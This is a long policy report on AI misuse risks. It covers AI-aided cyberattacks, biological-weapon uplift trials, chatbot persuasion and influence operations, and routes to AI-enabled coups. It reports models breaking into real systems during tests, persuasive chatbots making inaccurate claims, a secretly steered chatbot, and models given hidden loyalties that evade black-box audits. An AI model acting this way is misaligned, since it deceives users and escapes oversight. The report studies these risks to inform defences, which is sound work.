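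Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that this difference favours attackers. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that contrasts attackers' technical problems with the problems of defenders. An attacker can let an AI agent try things until something works, but a defender who gives an agent the same freedom on a live system risks the agent breaking what it is meant to protect.

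Websites can still be at risk when defenders find a flaw first. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They reported the flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes, but word had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of attacks. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

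AI helped the defenders here because they learned of the flaws before any known attack. But a very large number of website owners then had to act within days. If discoveries like this become common, security will increasingly depend on how fast people can install fixes. So far, AI has done much less to speed that up than to improve the search for flaws.

### When defensive spending loses value

Attackers also adapt to whatever defences they meet. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest between one attacker and one defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. The chance of a successful break-in is

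*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*))

Here *q*₀ is the chance if neither side uses AI, and *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack. *d* is the defender's investment, *δ* is its effectiveness per unit, and *s* is how much warning information the defender can process. When the attacker invests in AI, *h* rises and *δ* falls, and this fall in *δ* is the adversarial discount. For example, if a defender becomes good at detecting intruders, the attacker puts more effort into avoiding detection.

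Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a break-in without AI is 20%, that AI doubles the strength of the attack, and that the defender's investment makes *δds* equal to 3 before the attacker adapts:

| Attacker | Chance of break-in without defensive AI | Chance with defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI | 20% | 6% |
| Uses AI, but the defence stays fully effective | 33% | 11% |
| Uses AI and halves the defence's effectiveness | 33% | 17% |

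The defender's investment would have cut the risk by two-thirds if the attacker had only become stronger, but it cuts the risk by half because the attacker also adapts. The investment is still well worth making, though it leaves the defender almost as exposed as before either side used AI. A larger investment also gives the attacker more to gain from wearing the defence down, so defensive spending can at first lead the attacker to spend more. If the defence becomes strong enough and attackers cannot easily wear it down, AI attacks become unprofitable.

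Defensive spending loses the most value when an organisation has many separate systems to watch, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Suppose that, on one system, an extra unit of defensive AI lowers the risk twice as much as an extra unit of attacking AI raises it. If the same analysts must divide their attention equally among ten unconnected systems, the defender's extra unit has only a fifth as much effect as the attacker's. If every warning on one system were equally useful on the other nine, the defender would regain its full two-to-one advantage. With these numbers, the two sides are level when a warning is about 44% as useful on the other systems as on the one that produced it.

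AI makes it easier to attack several systems at once, but such an attack leaves traces in more places. Sharing warnings also helps defenders connect those traces, which may push attackers towards simpler and weaker methods. A criminal might move on to another victim, though a state that badly wants one organisation's secrets would probably keep trying.

Bono argues that the market will provide too little of this sharing. A company that strengthens only its own defences partly diverts attackers to other companies, while one that shares a warning helps everyone but receives only a small part of the benefit. This is a collective action problem like the one that leads developers to skimp on safety. The claim is the least secure part of Bono's argument because it does not follow from the formal model, which has only one defender.

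The model contains no data on real attacks, so it cannot show which side AI favours today. It does show why scanning one's own systems is not enough. Scanning reduces the discount, but defenders still have to turn each discovery into a safe change, while attackers adapt immediately.

### Why tests look worse than attacks

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The record number of fixes supports that claim for defenders, but the evidence is much weaker for attackers. In AISI's November tests, models invented ways through a well-protected network, yet the attacks the NCSC described that month relied on familiar weaknesses.

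Part of the gap comes from which models attackers can use. AISI tested the strongest available models without safeguards, but many attackers rely on open-weight models. AISI found that these are four to seven months behind in cyber ability. Attackers may also not need stronger models. When models from four American companies accidentally reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

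Records of real incidents tend to understate how much AI helps attackers, whereas tests without active defenders tend to overstate it. The records include only attacks that somebody noticed and linked to AI, so they are most likely to miss the most skilful attackers. A state that used a frontier model to find a zero-day would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of recorded attacks using zero-days found by AI is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals than about intelligence services.

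The evidence that AI helps skilled attackers work faster is fairly strong, because company reports and the NCSC's observations agree. Individual cases and what models can do alone suggest that AI also helps unskilled people, but nobody can yet say how many successful attacks this has added. The sources disagree most about zero-days. Models have found them in tests and for defenders, but the known AI-assisted attacks have rarely needed them. A rise in break-ins at organisations that had installed their updates promptly would suggest that attackers were starting to match what models have done in tests. The attacks that the NCSC described in November were not of this kind.

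## How much does AI help with biological weapons?

An AI model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, but a biological attack still needs a person in a laboratory. This makes it harder to measure how much AI helps with biological attacks. A model's high score on a test about viruses doesn't show that anyone could make a virus with its help.

AI companies and governments treat biological weapons as one of the most serious forms of misuse. A disease that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than a bomb, and the attacker could not take it back once released. Much of the knowledge is public, because scientists need it to develop vaccines and treatments. The main obstacle for attackers is the practical work of choosing, obtaining, producing and releasing an agent, and they could fail at every stage. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money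 and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths.

A model that only repeats textbooks therefore adds little danger, but one that could work out why an experiment keeps failing, the way an experienced colleague can, would remove much of the obstacle. Anthropic sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

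### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift trial compares people who use an AI model with people who don't. The participants may be novices, students or scientists with doctorates, and results for one group are weak evidence about the others. The comparison group usually has internet access but no AI, because an attacker could use a search engine anyway. Researchers often switch off the model's safeguards to measure what it can do rather than how often it refuses.

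In a written trial, participants answer questions or draft a plan, and experts grade the result. In a laboratory trial, participants carry out the lab work, and staff test whether the product is right. Written trials are quicker, but graders cannot always tell whether a plausible plan would work.

A large relative effect can also mislead. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, AI has doubled the success rate, but 90% of those using it still fail.

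The best-known early trials, in 2024, used written tasks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation asked people to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but both gains could have been due to chance. Models have improved so much since then that these results are now mainly of historical interest.

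### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

Experts average about 22% on the test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reports a score of 56% for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. Each question asks for all the correct statements in a list, so one mistake can lose the whole mark, and in a laboratory an expert can run another experiment. The experts' low score therefore doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong at work.

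The test is also becoming less able to distinguish between strong models. Mythos 5 scored one point lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although outside biodefence specialists who tried both thought Mythos 5 was more capable. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

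Novices can get much of this knowledge from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written tests over two months to ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and longer computer tasks to 47 people with scientific backgrounds. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, evidently because they asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers.

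### Plans on paper

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon and biosecurity experts graded the plans. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called the performance of people using the model "significantly greater" than that of people using Google or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the trial didn't test whether they would work.

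In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
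| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. Still, no procedure was complete, and even the best contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. Small differences in the table mean little because the groups were small and conditions varied. The group with the newer Opus model did worse than the group with the older one, perhaps because the earlier group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. More striking, the model did about as well without a biologist as with one.

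Two months later, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but less in obtaining and producing an agent, the stages that depend most on laboratory work. Experts found critical gaps in every team's plan.

A harmless exercise with the same model gave more worrying results. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams whose biologist didn't specialise in plant diseases beat all three teams whose biologist did. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

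Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can stand in for rare expertise on some tasks. The result fits that reading, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if they and the specialists were equally good. There was also no group without AI to show how far ahead the specialists would normally have been, and nobody tested whether the designs would work.

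Experts who tested these models repeatedly found that they tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that would be more likely to work, and that they often developed a flawed idea instead of challenging it. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One of them pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects.

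### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps with physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

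Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use language models. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together they resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

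| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, counting only people who met the attendance rule | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but with only nine successes in total, we can conclude almost nothing from the difference. The true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059), but it was significant among regular attenders (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

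The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The benefit is most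 likely modest, and the trial is much better evidence against a fivefold effect than against a twofold one.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

These results look weak beside the test scores from the same period, and specialists disagree about why. One explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. On this view, a novice can still get stuck in the lab even when a model can supply everything in the literature.

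Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, to review the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method of joining them.

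Just over half of the people in the AI group who requested materials (31 of 60) had no chance of success in their final attempt, however good their lab technique, because they used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. The original analysis had made lab technique look like the main problem, because 56 people had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. That figure is probably too high for the average novice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable.

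This matters for predictions because developers can correct bad advice much faster than people can learn a craft. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect new trials to find more uplift. But their evidence covers only the newer models' answers, and novices may still misunderstand a correct answer.

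SecureBio's scientists also think people exaggerate the practical barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), they and their colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

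The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But after eight weeks only 9 of 153 people had done all three core tasks, even though the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the tasks were simpler than real ones. Each basic skill may be easy to learn, but a beginner has to use many of them in sequence without a serious mistake.

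People can also fail to get information that a model could provide. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model find a fault. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots would not necessarily have changed the result.

### Old models and the wrong people

Sceptics can point to small effects in the only large laboratory trial and to plans that still contain fatal errors. A September 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Their evidence was examples of what models would explain. The laboratory trial came later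 and showed that much can go wrong between getting a good explanation and making the finished product.

The sceptics' best evidence is also going out of date quickly. Companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 has appeared. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposes running one about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading written biology test, so finding people who can organise such a trial is a larger obstacle than money.

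AI may add more risk by helping experts than by helping novices. A trained biologist may be missing only one piece of knowledge, while a novice has to get through every stage and is less able to notice when a model is wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" from the OpenAI model, although people still had to supply judgement. Gounder (2026) explains in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for risky biological research. Scientists can do risky research without meaning any harm, so these cases are not evidence of attempted attacks.

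Experts may gain the most from AI, but no published trial seems to have measured how much it helps them in a laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. It could also produce dangerous knowledge.

Even large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger in proportion. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That is plausible, since an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid getting caught. But the forecast is a guess about events with almost no precedent, and a doubling would still be very serious.

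### Protection before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to block help with weapons and make the model harder to steal. Anthropic described this as a "precautionary decision". After seeing the model's test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build a weapon, though it had not established that the model would do so.

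Anthropic thus put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Earlier models had scored below experts on biology tests, which was fairly good evidence that they were harmless. Once models outscored the experts, Anthropic no longer had that evidence, and nothing equally quick could replace it. The Active Site trial began a month after the decision. Anthropic would have had to wait nine months for the results, which showed that the effect was probably modest and possibly nil.

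The trial is somewhat awkward for Anthropic because participants could use Claude Opus 4, and critics can fairly conclude that the model gave novices little extra help. But safeguards take time to build. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it started building them while its best model still didn't need them, because it expected later models to. Those later models arrived within a year. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts.

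The case for precaution is weaker if a company can tighten safeguards later. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can do so within days of a bad result, and METR's author thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so it has more reason to wait for good evidence before release.

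Safeguards also impose a burden, mainly on honest scientists. Anthropic added further biology filters in June 2026, although it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold. It designed them to catch as much as possible so that it could launch sooner. By August the filters were blocking so much harmless work that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, according to *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology, and it gives vetted users fuller access.

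Safeguards also work only if they are switched on. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company revised its February assessment of the risk for the worse. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but they were using the models without the protection that Anthropic had thought necessary for everyone else.

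## Could AI help a few people deceive the public or seize power?

Anyone who wants power over a country mainly needs other people to believe or obey them. AI might help them persuade people by producing arguments and fakes in huge quantities. It might also do the work of soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse orders.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments so far on political persuasion by chatbots. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

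Talking to a model moved opinions by about 9 points on average, and by about 15 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Two common fears are that larger models will be far more persuasive and that models will tailor their arguments to each person. Both made some difference, but less than the way developers trained and instructed the model:

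| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

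Picking replies this way made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to a frontier model.

Models were generally most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but their claims were then less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a side effect, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A campaign would therefore gain little by lying on purpose, and would have little reason to check its facts.

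Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in the United States. Chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns. Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, since it made GPT-4.1 less so.

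Voters' views of well-known candidates seem harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### What happens outside the survey

Those experiments all put people into political conversations, which chatbot users rarely start themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could do by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

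Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted 1% of votes, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never saw it come up. Those who did saw a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Even this restrained campaign hurt the chatbot commercially, because its targets were more likely to think it was biased and less willing to keep using it.

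The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times as large as the effect of the secret campaign. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. Even a very small effect could decide a close election if the chatbot had enough users.

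### Cheap writing, few readers

Covert influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported on more than 40 networks that misused its models, and repeatedly found people adding AI to methods they already used. It rates the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Category 3 means material has spread to several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means it has reached mainstream media.

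The ratings below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and, for the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, from a separate account by OpenAI.

| Operation | Likely origin | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | One platform | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank | Russia | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
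| Posts for the Rybar network | Russia | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Several countries | A few hundred followers per page, but some articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Russia | Up to 3,000 followers per page, but articles on news sites | Low 4 |

The Rybar posts show most clearly that an operation could use AI to write posts with almost no effort but still needed accounts that people followed. One request to ChatGPT produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The account behind the most-viewed post had more than 600,000 followers, while the one behind the least-viewed post had 827.

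The African operation found readers by getting articles onto real news sites. Many were credited to Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists.

These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and the most successful operations may be the best hidden. View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the cases fit the results from Velez and colleagues. AI can be very persuasive to people who are already listening, but it has done much less to attract an audience.

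### Fraud needs fewer believers

A fraudster can profit from a few victims, without having to reach a large part of the public as a propagandist does. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses are about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that PPC Land gives for the FBI's complaint centre that year.

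The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This does not show that AI makes a given scam more profitable, because iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI total to investment scams, which involve large losses with or without AI. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and many victims probably cannot tell whether they were talking to a machine, but some of these frauds would have worked without AI.

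One scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Those who responded first talked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, then persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Because the victims wanted to talk, the scammers could have the long personal conversations that political campaigns struggle to get.

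### Ruling without other people's consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove an old protection against seizures of power, which is that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Even a dictator cannot personally arrest opponents, collect taxes and run the army, and coups have failed when soldiers or officials refused to help. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group could take and hold power without that cooperation.

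Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to such a seizure:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when the orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer secretly makes its models serve one person. Governments and armies then adopt the models, which might also pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
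- **Exclusive access.** A few company executives or officials control far better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, to hack or to design weapons.

The proposed safeguards are meant to make refusal possible again. Developers would train models not to help with coups and write the same limit into government contracts. Military AI would have to obey the law rather than one commander. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop a single insider from tampering with a model. Developers would also disclose what their models can do and share their strongest systems with several institutions that could check one another.

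### Which parts could AI do today?

AI models can already help with some of the preparation for a coup. They can write persuasive messages, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests they have taken over a simulated company network that had no active defenders. But a coup also requires physical control and legal authority. A model cannot hold a parliament building unless somebody gives it robots or weapons, and armies still depend on human soldiers. A model could draft a decree, but banks, judges and regional governors would have to treat it as valid.

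Deception might matter more during a coup than in an election. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research by Singh showing that visible signs of who has control and support influence armed units. An officer who expects a coup to succeed has good reason to join it. A convincing fake of a general surrendering might therefore need to fool only a few commanders for a few hours. This is an inference from research on coups, since AI is not known to have decided one.

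Researchers have begun to test the hidden-loyalty route. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could examine test models only from outside usually missed a hidden loyalty, even when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data reliably caught the tampering. This is encouraging only if someone independent can see the data, because an executive who ordered the tampering might also control the people doing the checking.

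Frontier companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, because they keep their strongest models to themselves. But no AI company commands a police force or an army. To seize a country, a company's leaders would need allies who did, or a technical lead large enough to build their own forces before anyone stopped them. That makes exclusive access the most speculative of the three routes, though a government and a company acting together would face fewer obstacles.

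Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was an early test of whether contracts can limit how a government uses AI. Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Such limits therefore protect the public only if every capable supplier insists on them or the law requires them. They are also an awkward way to protect democracy, because they let a private company decide what an elected government may do.

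### Governments already in power

A government that already controls the police and the courts can consolidate power without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their powers than because of classic coups. It calls this kind of consolidation "probably more plausible" than an AI-enabled coup. Hadshar has broadened her argument since 2025. In an interview with Qureshi, she argued that many people focus on deliberate seizures of power, but that gradual changes could concentrate power too.

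Surveillance is the clearest example. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of around 16 million, because people had to open the letters, listen to the calls and read the reports. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. This partly fulfils the prediction in *AI-Enabled Coups*, because a government that needs fewer informers and analysts has fewer people who might refuse to cooperate. But cheaper surveillance does not by itself show that a government has become more repressive or harder to remove.

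OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the chatbot to polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. The reports described more than 100 tactics, including fake complaints to get critics' accounts restricted and pressure on their families. One report described a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. OpenAI found an X account that had posted such an obituary in August 2023.

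The operations used Chinese AI models that the staff ran themselves. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the operation apparently went ahead without it. The campaign's public results were poor, and none of the campaign videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views. Low view counts are less reassuring for dissidents, because harassment can succeed even if only the victim sees it.

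This is much better evidence of danger than there is for any AI-enabled coup, but it does not show AI replacing officials. The effort still employed at least hundreds of people, and many of its tactics needed no AI. The progress reports came from someone with a reason to impress superiors, although OpenAI matched some of the claims to real posts.

### Protection from the many or from the few

Keeping the strongest AI in a few trusted hands reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it makes abuse by the trusted few more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one holder does so is about 63% with 1,000 holders and about 0.5% with five. But if one of the five misuses the model, almost nobody else has a comparable one to resist with. The 0.5% figure may also be too low, because such a position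 might attract people who want power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone is not a catastrophe, so anyone predicting one has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* offers part of an explanation, since those institutions ultimately rely on people who can refuse an order.

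How much to restrict access to AI probably depends on the ability. Restricting detailed help with biological weapons would take little political power from the public and could prevent a very large harm. Restricting persuasive chatbots would achieve less, because a small open-source model can already be about as persuasive as some much larger ones. Governments are the likely abusers of surveillance, so limiting the technology to governments would not solve the problem.

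Hadshar's proposal that several branches of government should have the best AI systems would avoid both extremes. A parliamentary committee could use a strong model to examine a ministry's spending or its use of surveillance without giving the model to the public. The committee would still need the legal right to see the ministry's records, and a supplier that the ministry could not pressure. Open-weight release would spread power further, but it would also give criminals the model.

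## Can dangerous abilities be kept from malicious users?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can choose who uses it and for what, and can change those choices later. This control is imperfect, and it is much less useful once somebody publishes a model with the same abilities. Developers can therefore keep a dangerous ability from most malicious users for some months, but so far not for much longer.

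### Five layers of protection

One layer of protection is refusal training, in which developers teach the model to decline harmful requests. They usually add classifiers that screen requests and answers, and they can improve these classifiers without retraining the main model.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, because a series of requests can be suspicious even if each one looks harmless. This requires records, so Anthropic began storing business customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Identity checks let a developer give a hospital's security team help that it refuses to strangers.

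The last layer is security against theft of the model's parameters. The filters, monitoring and identity checks all depend on it, because a thief who has the parameters can run the model without those safeguards.

Even an accurate filter can block far more honest requests than malicious ones, mainly because almost all users are honest. To use invented numbers, if 100 requests in every million are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of them but also blocks 1% of honest requests would stop 99 malicious requests and almost 10,000 honest ones. To catch the last malicious request, a developer may have to turn away thousands more honest users, some of whom will go to a competitor with weaker filters.

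### One model, two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

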